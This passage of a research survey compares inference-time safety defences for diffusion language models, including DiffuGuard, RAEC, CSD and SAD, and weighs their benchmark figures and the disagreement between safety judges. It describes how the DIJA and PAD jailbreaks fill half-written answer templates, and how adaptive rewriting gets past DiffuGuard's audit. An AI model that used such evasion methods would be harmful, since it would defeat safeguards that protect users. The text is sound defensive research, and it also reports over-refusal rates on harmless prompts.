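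The other half of DiffuGuard targets jailbreaks built for diffusion models. Two such attacks, PAD and DIJA, give the model a half-written answer, such as "Step 1:" followed by blanks, and let it fill in the rest. DiffuGuard runs the plain request through the model on its own and averages the activations at the output layer. It then compares them with the average for the full attack prompt at the first denoising step:

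divergence = 1 − cos(h_plain, h_full)

If the divergence reaches 0.1, DiffuGuard re-masks 90% of the tokens in the first finished block, bars the original tokens from those positions, and fills them again in eight extra steps. In the LLaDA experiments, one block covered the whole 128-token answer.

This audit measures how far the attack template moves the model away from its reaction to the plain request, without examining the answer. It therefore needs the plain request separately from the template. A benchmark supplies it, but a real attacker would not, and the published algorithm lists the separation as a step without explaining how to do it. The repair also guarantees only that the wording will change, which does not ensure that the new text is safer.

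Li and colleagues tested four models against six sets of attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. DiffuGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered it to 14.7%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Against DIJA, almost all of the protection comes from the audit and repair. LLaDA's attack success rate was 98.1% without them and 51.9% with them. GSM8K accuracy fell by three points on LLaDA and one on Dream.

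An attacker who knows about the audit can often get past it. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite PAD prompts to keep the divergence low, the attack success rate against DiffuGuard with the reminder rose from 24.4% to 65.6% on LLaDA and from 37.3% to 84.6% on Dream. They still call the defence robust, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

### When refusals appear and why they fail

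Wang and colleagues measured when during generation a model settles on refusing or complying. In LLaDA-Instruct and Dream-Instruct, "sorry" and "can't" most often become the top guess within the first 8% of denoising steps and the first 2% to 8% of answer positions.

To test how much position matters, they wrote either a refusal or "Sure, here are the following steps:" into the blank 128-token answer before generation began. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe.

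| Model and inserted phrase | No phrase | At the start | Halfway through | Three quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream-Base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 48.6% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA-Instruct, compliance | 1.3% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream-Instruct, compliance | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

A phrase at the start of the answer has by far the largest effect, but a phrase late in the answer also affects LLaDA. Every phrase was in place from the first step, so the table shows the effect of position, not timing.

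To test the effect of timing, Wang and colleagues chose a step and fixed a refusal word in place if it was the model's top guess at any blank position. Most of the benefit was gone after step 8 in the Base models, and it disappeared around steps 16 to 32 in the Instruct models. Part of this decline could arise because a refusal word is less often the top guess at later steps, and the intervention has no effect when it isn't. In a cleaner test, Li and colleagues forced the first word of LLaDA's answer to be "Sorry" at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of 64, and earlier insertion again worked better.

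These experiments support acting early, as SAD does, at least against jailbreaks. They are weaker evidence for acting early against toxic continuations, because a refusal usually depends on a few opening words, while an insult can appear anywhere in a text.

Wang and colleagues also found that a refusal often starts to form even when the final answer is unsafe. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was the top guess at some point in the first 16 positions, but the sampler kept a refusal word in only 4.1% of these answers. The refusal signal lasted 7.4 steps on average in unsafe answers and 21.3 steps in safe ones. Dream showed the same pattern, with 4.9 and 18.8 steps.

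Their method, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), keeps the refusal word before the signal fades. During the early steps, it adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal tokens at each of the leading positions, and does the same for compliance tokens such as "Sure" and "Step". RAEC writes in the likeliest refusal token when three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

- the refusal total is above a threshold (about 0.6% for LLaDA);
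- it exceeds the compliance total by a set margin;
- a refusal token is among the model's top guesses.

The refusal list comes from comparing the Instruct model with its Base version on harmful prompts. For Dream, it includes ordinary words such as "really" and "information". Wang and colleagues removed words that are also common in harmless answers, but they identified those words using coding problems, and ordinary words like these are rare in code. Some of the measured refusal signals may therefore have nothing to do with refusing.

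RAEC's gains are moderate. On HarmBench, it lowered the attack success rate from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. When DIJA rewrote the same requests, RAEC lowered the rate from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream. Accuracy on maths problems and news classification changed by at most half a point. The main comparison leaves out harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which are the ones RAEC is most likely to refuse by mistake.

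### Shifting the activations

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts can steer LLaDA throughout denoising, although in the paper's safety tests the steering weakened LLaDA's refusals. The CSD method, from *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee and Han, 2026), uses a similar steering direction to make answers safer.

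In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, they collected 5,763 WildJailbreak prompts that LLaDA had answered harmfully and paired each answer with one of 20 differently worded refusals. The two groups give the direction v in the same way as in SADDER. During the early steps, CSD changes the activation h at every prompt position and every masked position:

h_new = h − β ⟨h, v⟩ v

In the two-number example used for SADDER, v was (0.8, 0.6), and the activation (3, 1) had a score of 3.0 before the midpoint was subtracted. With β = 1, CSD subtracts 3.0 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (0.6, −0.8), which has a score of zero. A higher score leads to a larger shift. The formula also raises negative scores towards zero, which moves some activations in the harmful direction.

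Lee and Han include the prompt when they estimate how strongly to steer, because nearly every position in the answer is still masked in the early steps. SADDER's gate scores only the blank positions, so it lacks the extra information that the prompt provides.

After the first draft is complete, CSD remasks every token whose score exceeds a threshold and rewrites it with the steering still on. It repeats this until no token exceeds the threshold or it reaches a limit. On 50 prompts that LLaDA had answered harmfully, the full method left 18% of the answers harmful. Without the early steering the figure was 54%, and without remasking it was 56%. Remasking without steering during the rewrite left 66% harmful, so remasking seems to help only when the rewrite is steered.

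The abstract reports that CSD reduces jailbreak success to 0.64%, which is Dream's average on AdvBench and the best result across two models and two benchmarks. LLaDA's average on AdvBench fell only from 44.0% to 31.1%. The Dream result depends mainly on DIJA, whose success rate fell from 99.23% to 0.19%. All six DIJA figures that Lee and Han give for the unprotected models and rival defences on AdvBench match those in Li and colleagues' DiffuGuard paper to the second decimal, which suggests that Lee and Han copied them. Li and colleagues used a different judge, half as many denoising steps and a higher temperature, so the comparison is unreliable.

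The abstract also describes quality as close to the original model's. This is roughly true of LLaDA, whose accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, fell from 21.0% to 18.2%, but not of Dream, whose accuracy fell from 30.2% to 9.8%.

A later revision of the paper adds a detector that decides when to intervene. Given a harmful and a harmless generation state, it ranks the harmful one higher 98.8% of the time for LLaDA and 99.2% for Dream. Lee and Han also retested all the defences, with three runs each. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three kinds of attack and two judges, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss.

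| Model and benchmark | No defence | Prompt reminder | DiffuGuard | Revised CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, JailbreakBench | 41.4% | 50.7% | 33.5% | 22.7% |
| LLaDA, HarmBench | 50.4% | 50.5% | 39.4% | 24.9% |
| LLaDA, StrongREJECT | 47.5% | 50.2% | 40.8% | 25.6% |
| Dream, JailbreakBench | 18.5% | 15.8% | 42.2% | 17.3% |
| Dream, HarmBench | 21.3% | 14.7% | 43.4% | 19.3% |
| Dream, StrongREJECT | 21.0% | 17.4% | 38.0% | 18.5% |

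The revised method cuts successful attacks by about half on LLaDA but makes little difference on Dream, where a plain reminder in the prompt works better. If the detector works as well on these attacks as on its own test data, the weak point on Dream must be the steering.

DiffuGuard's results on Dream probably reflect a failed reproduction, because between 68% and 97% of the outputs were empty, repetitive or otherwise broken. In Li and colleagues' own tests, Dream with DiffuGuard still solved 76% of GSM8K problems.

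The baselines also differ between papers. On StrongREJECT requests rewritten by DIJA, unprotected LLaDA gave unsafe answers 89% of the time in Lee and Han's revision but 8.6% in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and named attack.

### Steering towards a safe example

SAD and CSD push away from unsafe text. The method in Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, pulls the draft towards a reference text that has the desired quality. At each step, ILRR masks the reference to the same noise level as the draft and runs both through the model. At selected layers it then changes the draft's activations:

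h_draft ← h_draft + α ( A(h_ref) − A(h_draft) )

A is a moving average over neighbouring positions. With α = 1, the update replaces the draft's local average with the reference's and leaves each position's deviation from that average unchanged. This is meant to transfer the general tone of the reference without copying its words.

Avrahami and Nachmani tested this on the 791 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. They wrote 20 safe references, matched each prompt with the three most similar ones, and had LLaDA generate 40 tokens at a time. The share of toxic outputs fell from 40.9% to 8.0%, according to a toxicity classifier based on the RoBERTa language model. They do not report fluency for this test, so the effect on text quality is unclear.

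They tested whether the content of the references matters, which the SAD papers do not. In a sentiment task, intact references produced the desired sentiment in 97.3% of outputs. Shuffling all the words lowered this to 61.3%, and grammatical nonsense lowered it to 37.3%. The effect therefore depends on what the references mean, not just on disturbing the activations.

### Fixed scores for tokens

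DLM-SWAI resembles SAD more closely, because it also changes the token probabilities directly. An and Han (2026), in *DLM-SWAI*, count how often each token appears in toxic and in non-toxic text. Let n₁ and n₂ be a token's counts in the non-toxic and the toxic collection, each with a small amount added to avoid zeros, and let N₁ and N₂ be the totals. The token's score s is

s = δ / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), with δ = log( n₁ / (N₁ − n₁) ) − log( n₂ / (N₂ − n₂) )

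The numerator measures how much more typical the token is of non-toxic text, and the denominator reduces the score when the counts are small. During generation, DLM-SWAI restricts s to the range −8 to 8, multiplies it by a strength λ, and adds the result to the token's logit (its unnormalised log-probability) at every masked position.

A word that appears 90 times in the toxic collection and 10 times in a non-toxic collection of the same size has a score of about −6.6. With λ = 0.7, the setting for LLaDA, and a temperature of 1, the word becomes about 100 times less likely relative to a neutral word. A word with counts of 9 and 1 has the same ratio but much less evidence, so it becomes only about four times less likely. Words equally common in both collections have scores near zero.

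The scores never change with context, so "shoot" gets the same penalty in a basketball report as in a threat. Stronger settings also damage the text. At λ = 2, the outputs in a politeness test collapsed into repetition.

On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 92.5% of outputs counted as non-toxic with DLM-SWAI, compared with 83.0% when An and Han instructed the model to avoid toxicity and 80.0% with activation steering. But the average score from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, was lower with the instruction (0.124) than with DLM-SWAI (0.146), so it is unclear whether DLM-SWAI works better than the instruction. The comparison also has no run without any steering, so it does not show how much toxicity either approach removed.

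### Spending more computation

Best-of-N needs no access to the model's internals. If each output is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, and the scoring model makes no mistakes, best-of-N returns an unsafe output only when all N candidates are unsafe, which has probability p^N. At the 40.9% rate in Avrahami and Nachmani's test, that would leave 16.7% of outputs toxic with two candidates and 2.8% with four, but they measured 24.9% and 13.2%.

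The likely reason is that some prompts lead to toxic text more often than others, and extra candidates help least on those prompts. If half the prompts led to toxic text 10% of the time and the other half 72% of the time, the average would be 41%, but best-of-2 would only reduce it to 26% and best-of-4 to 13%.

Feynman-Kac steering tries to use the same computation better by comparing drafts before they are finished. It writes several in parallel, and at intervals a reward model scores the text each one is likely to become. The method then draws a new set of drafts with replacement, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be chosen. With four drafts weighted 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the best gets 1.6 copies on average and the worst 0.4. This tends to remove bad drafts early, but the reward model has to score incomplete text, and repeated copying makes the drafts more alike.

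Avrahami and Nachmani quote results for this method from an earlier paper, obtained with four times the computation of a single output. On LLaDA, 69.4% of outputs had the desired positive sentiment, against 48.2% for best-of-N. On MDLM, the better of two settings reached 37.4%, about the same as best-of-N at 36.7%. ILRR reached at least 97.7% on LLaDA with twice the computation of a single output. These results are for sentiment and may not carry over to safety.

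Two defences that need less computation act on the prompt. A prompt reminder adds an instruction to refuse harmful requests. In Li and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average attack success rate from 47.9% to about 33% but had almost no effect on the DIJA attack. A perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a second language model assigns too low a probability. It catches attacks that append gibberish, but it lowered the average success rate only to about 42%.

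### How the methods compare

| Method | Source of the safety signal | What it modifies | Examples or classifier needed | Extra model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | Match between the draft and unsafe texts | Token probabilities at all masked positions | A few hundred unsafe texts | None |
| SADDER | The same match, plus activations | Token probabilities at selected positions | Unsafe texts, plus prompts with harmful and safe responses | None, or up to one per step with remasking |
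| CSD (first version) | Activations | Activations, then risky tokens | Prompts with harmful and safe responses | Several for each round of rewriting |
| DiffuGuard | Gap between the plain request and the full prompt | Choice of guesses to keep, then the first block | The plain request, without the attack template | One for the audit, eight for a repair |
| RAEC | Probabilities of refusal words | Choice of guesses to keep | Base and Instruct models, harmful and harmless prompts | None |
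| Activation steering | Contrast between two sets of prompts | Activations | Two sets of prompts | None |
| ILRR | A text with the desired quality | Activations | At least one reference text | One per step |
| DLM-SWAI | Token counts in labelled text | Token probabilities at all masked positions | Toxic and non-toxic text | None |
| Best-of-N | Scoring model | Choice among finished texts | Classifier | N − 1 complete generations, plus scoring |
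| Feynman-Kac steering | Reward model | Choice among unfinished drafts | Classifier | One complete generation per additional draft, plus scoring |
| Prompt reminder | The model's own safety training | Prompt | None | None |
| Perplexity filter | Unusual wording | Whether the model answers | A second language model | One by the second model |

SAD is the only method in the table whose policy is just a list of unsafe texts. DLM-SWAI also starts from texts, but it needs safe ones as well and reduces them all to one number per token. SAD keeps each text separate, so in principle it can steer outputs away from a particular article or private record. Methods that use a single direction or a table of token scores cannot target an individual text in this way.

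However, the list of unsafe reference texts has to cover everything SAD should block, because SAD makes no use of what the model has already learned about harmful requests. RAEC and CSD build on the model's refusals instead. SAD also matches exact tokens at exact positions, so it can miss a paraphrase, while methods that work on activations have a better chance of recognising similar meanings.

SAD's most basic gap is that it has no safe examples, which is why it also penalises common words such as "the". DLM-SWAI avoids this by comparing toxic text with non-toxic text. Adding a list of safe texts to SAD could also prevent this, and would provide a rough estimate of the safe data that its unsafe weight leaves out.

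## Jailbreaks, refusals and disagreement between judges

The SAD and SADDER papers both test their methods against DIJA and PAD, two jailbreaks specific to diffusion models. In the SAD paper, the correction made PAD much less successful. A later test by the same research group found no such benefit.

### SAD's original results

Yusuf and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models under the protocol of the DiffuGuard paper. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and used the 1,000 HarmBench answers described earlier as references. The table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak prompts, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

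| Model and attack | No defence | SAD | DiffuGuard | DiffuGuard + SAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct, DIJA | 59.5% | 57.4% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| LLaDA-Instruct, PAD | 45.6% | 29.6% | 46.4% | 30.2% |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 64.3% | 62.8% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| LLaDA-1.5, PAD | 43.6% | 29.0% | 45.2% | 28.6% |
| Dream-Instruct, DIJA | 61.7% | 54.8% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Dream-Instruct, PAD | 15.4% | 14.8% | 17.4% | 15.0% |

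SAD cut PAD's success by about a third on both LLaDA models. It did little against DIJA on LLaDA or PAD on Dream.

SAD and DiffuGuard cover different attacks, but the table gives little sign that they reinforce each other against the same one. The paper calls SAD complementary to DiffuGuard and points out that adding it to DiffuGuard lowered PAD's success rate on LLaDA-1.5 by 16.6 points. However, DiffuGuard alone did not reduce PAD's success at all, and the combination worked about as well as SAD alone. Against DIJA, nearly all of the reduction came from DiffuGuard. The exception is DIJA on Dream, where adding SAD to DiffuGuard lowered the success rate from 6.4% to 3.1%, though the unsafe rate according to Llama Guard 3 rose from 30.6% to 35.2%.

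Simpler defences did better than SAD on LLaDA-Instruct. A safety reminder in the prompt lowered PAD's success rate to 15.6%, and adding SAD lowered it further to 11.8%. A perplexity filter lowered DIJA's success rate to 12.2%, and adding SAD made almost no difference.

Because each figure comes from the best setting found, some of SAD's gain could be due to selection. The PAD rates are multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 prompts, so a rate near 45% would vary by about 2 points by chance. If ten settings were equally good, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 3 points below the true rate. Selection could explain the small gains against DIJA on LLaDA, but not a 16-point drop.

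The overlap between references and test prompts on HarmBench could also have inflated the results. On HarmBench requests, SAD lowered PAD's success from 40.5% to 30.0% for LLaDA-Instruct and from 42.0% to 31.5% for LLaDA-1.5. If SAD had benefited mainly from the overlap, its gains should have been largest there. But for LLaDA-Instruct, the 10.5-point drop on HarmBench was smaller than the drops on WildJailbreak (16.0 points), AdvBench (14.2) and JailbreakBench (17.0). The overlap is a flaw in the HarmBench test, but it probably does not explain the overall result.

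### The held-out test

For the SADDER paper, Yusuf and colleagues set aside 100 HarmBench requests that they had not used in development. They ran each attack three times per request. These are the attack success rates, again according to the HarmBench classifier:

| Method | LLaDA, DIJA | LLaDA, PAD | Dream, DIJA | Dream, PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.7% | 58.7% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
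| Full SAD | 77.0% | 63.3% | 85.3% | 52.7% |
| SADDER, gate only | 79.0% | 57.7% | 77.7% | 52.7% |
| SADDER with warm-up | 78.3% | 57.0% | 78.7% | 42.7% |
| CSD | 48.7% | 30.3% | 68.0% | 33.3% |

With full SAD, PAD succeeded slightly more often on both models. The increases are too small to show that SAD does harm, since the full-SAD result on LLaDA had a standard deviation of 7.5 points between runs. But the test does not support the large reduction reported earlier. A 10-point reduction from the unguided LLaDA model's rate would have given about 49%, which is below the 95% interval for LLaDA with full SAD (56.3% to 70.3%).

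SADDER had its clearest effect against the PAD attack on Dream, where the version with a warm-up lowered the attack's success rate by 9.0 points (95% interval 2.3 to 15.7). It had no clear effect on PAD with LLaDA or on DIJA with either model. CSD, which edits activations, lowered the success rate much more for all four pairs of attack and model, but the resulting answers were less fluent. On Dream under PAD, their perplexity was 23.7, compared with 10.4 for SADDER with warm-up and 8.5 without a defence.

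The two papers' tests differ in many ways:

| | SAD paper | SADDER paper |
|---|---|---|
| References | 1,000 answers from a LLaMA model to HarmBench requests | 357 answers from LLaDA-Instruct to WildJailbreak prompts |
| HarmBench requests tested | probably 400 | 100, all from the "standard" category |
| Denoising steps | 64 | 128 |
| Temperature | 0.5 | 1 |
| Choice of settings | lowest success rate in the test itself | development requests |
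| PAD success without a defence, LLaDA-Instruct | 40.5% | 58.7% |
| PAD success without a defence, Dream-Instruct | 12.7% | 51.7% |

The last two rows show that the attack itself was far more effective in the later test, especially on Dream. Whatever caused this may also have made PAD harder to defend against. The higher temperature, extra steps and choice of requests could all have contributed. The change of references could matter too, because SAD compares texts word by word, and answers from different models may share few words. The smaller number of references is a less likely cause, since a few hundred were enough in the toxicity tests. The papers also give different formulas for the correction.

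Neither paper changes these factors one at a time, so the cause of the gap is unknown. Running the later test with the original 1,000 references and guidance strength would be a good first step. Until someone does, the held-out result better indicates what a new user should expect, because they will also have to choose settings before seeing the attacks.

### When a model stops saying "I'm sorry"

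More puzzlingly, the SAD paper reports that SAD greatly reduced refusals of WildJailbreak prompts without DIJA or PAD. The refusal rate fell from 87.4% to 6.6% for LLaDA-Instruct, from 83.0% to 6.0% for LLaDA-1.5, and from 83.2% to 40.7% for Dream. Yet the attack success rate for LLaDA-Instruct barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. On AdvBench, LLaDA-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 3.5%, while the attack success rate stayed at zero.

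Llama Guard's ratings were less favorable to SAD. When SAD was added to a prompt reminder, the unsafe rate for LLaDA-Instruct on AdvBench rose from zero to 6.0%. When it was added to DiffuGuard, the rate on HarmBench rose from 4.6% to 11.8%.

Yusuf and colleagues suggest that these increases may not reflect real harm. In their view, SAD moves the model from flat refusals to discussing the topic, and Llama Guard reacts to the change in style even when the content is harmless. They add that a prompt reminder strengthens the effect, and that an increase of one to three points on JailbreakBench is only one to three answers. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a real loss of safety unless people read the answers.

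The small-sample argument does not apply to AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. A six-point increase there means about 31 more answers flagged as unsafe.

Their evidence for the style effect comes from *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model rewrote answers in different styles and several safety judges then rated them. A storytelling style raised Llama Guard's false-positive rate by 6 percentage points, as their argument requires, but it also raised the HarmBench classifier's rate of missed harms by 24 points. A change of style could therefore make Llama Guard too strict or the HarmBench classifier too lenient, and in the second case the stable success rate would be the misleading figure. Rewriting answers as bullet points slightly improved every judge's performance. The study shows that style can affect judges, but it didn't test a shift from refusal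 to discussion, so it can't establish what happened here.

The SAD paper also supports its argument with the HarmBench success rate, which fell or stayed near zero in the same conditions. However, it reports one judge's success rate and the other judge's unsafe rate, each from the setting where that rate was lowest, so the two figures may describe different answers.

The refusal detector is another weak point. It searches for stock phrases anywhere in an answer, and all four printed answers in the paper's example of a PAD attack contain one. Yet the reported refusal rate for LLaDA-Instruct under PAD is 0.6% without a defence and 1.0% with SAD, so either the example is very unusual or the detector did not work as described.

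SAD makes ordinary words less likely when they appear in the references, and this side effect could also explain the collapse in refusals. Suppose LLaDA would open an answer with "I" 90% of the time, and 10 of the 1,000 references begin with that word. At the first step, with η = 2, an opening that no reference uses and that had a probability of only 0.0001 becomes about 200 times as likely as "I". The model could lose its usual refusal phrase this way and still decline in other words. The references may even have included refusals, since the paper does not mention removing any from the LLaMA model's answers. Counting the references that begin with "I" would be an easy check.

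The later experiments fit this explanation. For the SADDER paper, the researchers removed refusals from the references, and full SAD then left the refusal rate almost unchanged. Several other settings had also changed, so this result doesn't prove the explanation.

### Refusing harmless questions

Yusuf and colleagues tested refusals on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and also on its 200 unsafe ones. They counted refusals in two ways, by matching the opening of each answer against a list of stock phrases and by having WildGuard read the whole answer. These are the results for Dream-Instruct:

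| Method | Safe prompts refused: phrases | Safe prompts refused: WildGuard | Unsafe prompts refused: phrases | Unsafe prompts refused: WildGuard | Harmful answers to unsafe prompts: WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.9% | 55.5% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Full SAD | 46.0% | 58.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| SADDER, gate only | 26.1% | 41.1% | 92.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| SADDER with warm-up | 7.1% | 17.9% | 69.5% | 91.5% | 6.9% |
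| Random positions | 22.5% | 39.2% | 74.2% | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| DiffuGuard | 6.7% | 64.1% | 13.5% | 75.8% | 23.2% |

Unguided Dream refused more than half of the harmless questions. SADDER with warm-up lowered the refusal rate to 17.9%. WildGuard returned no usable label for some answers, more often for the unguided model, so the two rates cover slightly different sets. On the 602 pairs where both answers had labels, the reduction was 35.4 percentage points (95% interval 29.3 to 41.6).

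As refusals fell, the share of harmful answers to unsafe prompts rose from zero to 6.9%, about 41 of the 597 labelled answers. Whether this is a good trade depends on the use. A homework helper that refuses half of all innocent questions is nearly useless, but 7 harmful answers per 100 dangerous requests would be too many for a public chatbot. A lower refusal rate also does not mean that the new answers are helpful, and Yusuf and colleagues do not claim that they are.

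It is unclear why the version with warm-up differs so much from full SAD, because the warm-up is itself a period of full SAD. The gate's choice of positions does not seem to explain the lower refusal rate, since correcting randomly chosen positions lowered over-refusal to 39.2%, about as far as the gate did without a warm-up.

The changes were smaller on LLaDA-Instruct, which refused only 20.7% of harmless questions to begin with. Full SAD left the rate at 20.9%, and SADDER with warm-up lowered it to 16.3%.

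The two ways of counting refusals can give very different results. For LLaDA with SADDER and warm-up, phrase matching found refusals in 53.5% of answers to unsafe prompts, while WildGuard found them in 97.5%. Apparently, nearly half of the answers were refusals that did not begin with a stock phrase. This makes it more plausible that many of the refusals that disappeared in the SAD paper were only reworded, although that paper's detector also searched beyond the opening and should have missed fewer.

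When Dream ran with DiffuGuard, WildGuard classified 64.1% of its answers to harmless prompts as refusals, while phrase matching flagged 6.7%. By WildGuard's count, DiffuGuard made over-refusal worse, though the phrase-matching result alone would suggest it had nearly solved the problem.

### Three judges reading the same answers

Judges disagree most about harmfulness. Under DIJA and PAD, a finished answer contains some of the attacker's text, and a judge may react to that instead of to what the model wrote. Yusuf and colleagues therefore had three judges assess the DIJA answers twice, once complete and once with only the parts the model filled in. The table shows the share of Dream's answers that each judge counted as harmful, first for the complete answer and then for the model's text alone.

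| Method | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.0% / 76.0% | 80.7% / 48.7% | 97.3% / 97.3% |
| Full SAD | 85.3% / 80.3% | 83.0% / 42.3% | 97.3% / 96.3% |
| SADDER, gate only | 77.7% / 72.3% | 81.7% / 57.3% | 96.7% / 97.3% |
| SADDER with warm-up | 78.7% / 75.7% | 79.7% / 39.7% | 96.3% / 96.0% |
| CSD | 68.0% / 45.0% | 82.3% / 41.7% | 98.0% / 97.3% |
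| DiffuGuard | 33.3% / 22.0% | 84.0% / 44.7% | 98.3% / 98.3% |

According to the HarmBench classifier, DiffuGuard was by far the best defence. But Llama Guard flagged more complete answers with DiffuGuard than without any defence. WildGuard flagged almost everything, so its results on this attack cannot be used to distinguish a good defence from a bad one.

The HarmBench classifier's narrower standard explains part of the difference. As *SafeStart* (2026) notes, it requires a "non-minimal instance" of the requested behaviour, so garbled instructions do not qualify. With DiffuGuard, the answers had a perplexity of 537, compared with 11.4 for unguided Dream. Llama Guard flags unsafe content, which can remain in garbled text. The low HarmBench figure may therefore mean that DiffuGuard mostly made the answers unusable. A milder version of DiffuGuard, which left the attacker's text unchanged and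 used a different threshold, produced more fluent answers (perplexity 46.6), and DIJA succeeded against it 69.3% of the time.

Llama Guard also wrongly flags many harmless responses on this kind of material. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that Llama Guard flagged 35.3% of the harmless responses in a HarmBench test and missed only 3.7% of the harmful ones. If 33.3% of DiffuGuard's answers were harmful, a judge with those error rates would flag about 56%, which is well above the HarmBench figure but far below 84.0%.

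The attacker's text accounts for much of the rest. When Yusuf and colleagues removed it, Llama Guard's figure for DiffuGuard fell to 44.7%. For unguided Dream it fell from 80.7% to 48.7%, while the HarmBench figure fell by only six points. But Llama Guard may miss harm in the shortened text that it would otherwise catch, because a sentence that completes a dangerous instruction can seem harmless without the words around it. The shortened text also omits any of the attacker's text that DiffuGuard rewrote.

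The judges still disagreed when they scored only the model's own text, without the attacker's. SADDER without warm-up did better than full SAD by 8.0 points (95% interval 2.7 to 13.3) according to the HarmBench classifier, but worse by 15.0 points (8.0 to 22.0) according to Llama Guard. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, so a researcher who used only one of these judges would confidently conclude that one method is safer, but which method would depend on the judge.

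SADDER with warm-up looks better on DIJA when Llama Guard scores only the model's own text, with an unsafe rate 11.7 points lower than the unguided model's on LLaDA and 9.0 points lower on Dream. The other two judges' scores showed no clear improvement.

Even SADDER's best jailbreak result, a nine-point drop in PAD's success rate on Dream, depends on the judge. The rate also fell under Llama Guard, from 64.0% to 55.0%, but rose slightly under WildGuard, from 66.0% to 69.0%. For SADDER without warm-up, the rate under WildGuard rose to 80.0% and refusals fell from 30.3% to 16.7%, although there was almost no change under the other two judges. SADDER without warm-up may therefore have weakened Dream's resistance to PAD.

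These problems also occur outside diffusion models. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight safety judges on 600 replies after changing the replies' tone or framing but not their content. Most judges' verdicts barely changed, but some judges had blind spots. Even on the unchanged replies, the judges disagreed about which of the tested models was safest. A judge can also be unsuited to a benchmark. *SafeStart* treats the HarmBench classifier only as a second opinion on StrongREJECT, because the classifier wasn't trained on prompts in that format. The SAD paper uses the same classifier for its StrongREJECT success rates.

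Having people read a sample of the answers would help settle such disputes, but neither paper reports doing this. The SAD paper prints one answer that shows why it is needed. When asked for a campaign to discourage employers from hiring disabled people, Dream with SAD wrote a first objective about raising awareness of stereotypes and a second that repeated the discriminatory aim. Llama Guard labelled the answer safe, which Yusuf and colleagues count as a mistake.
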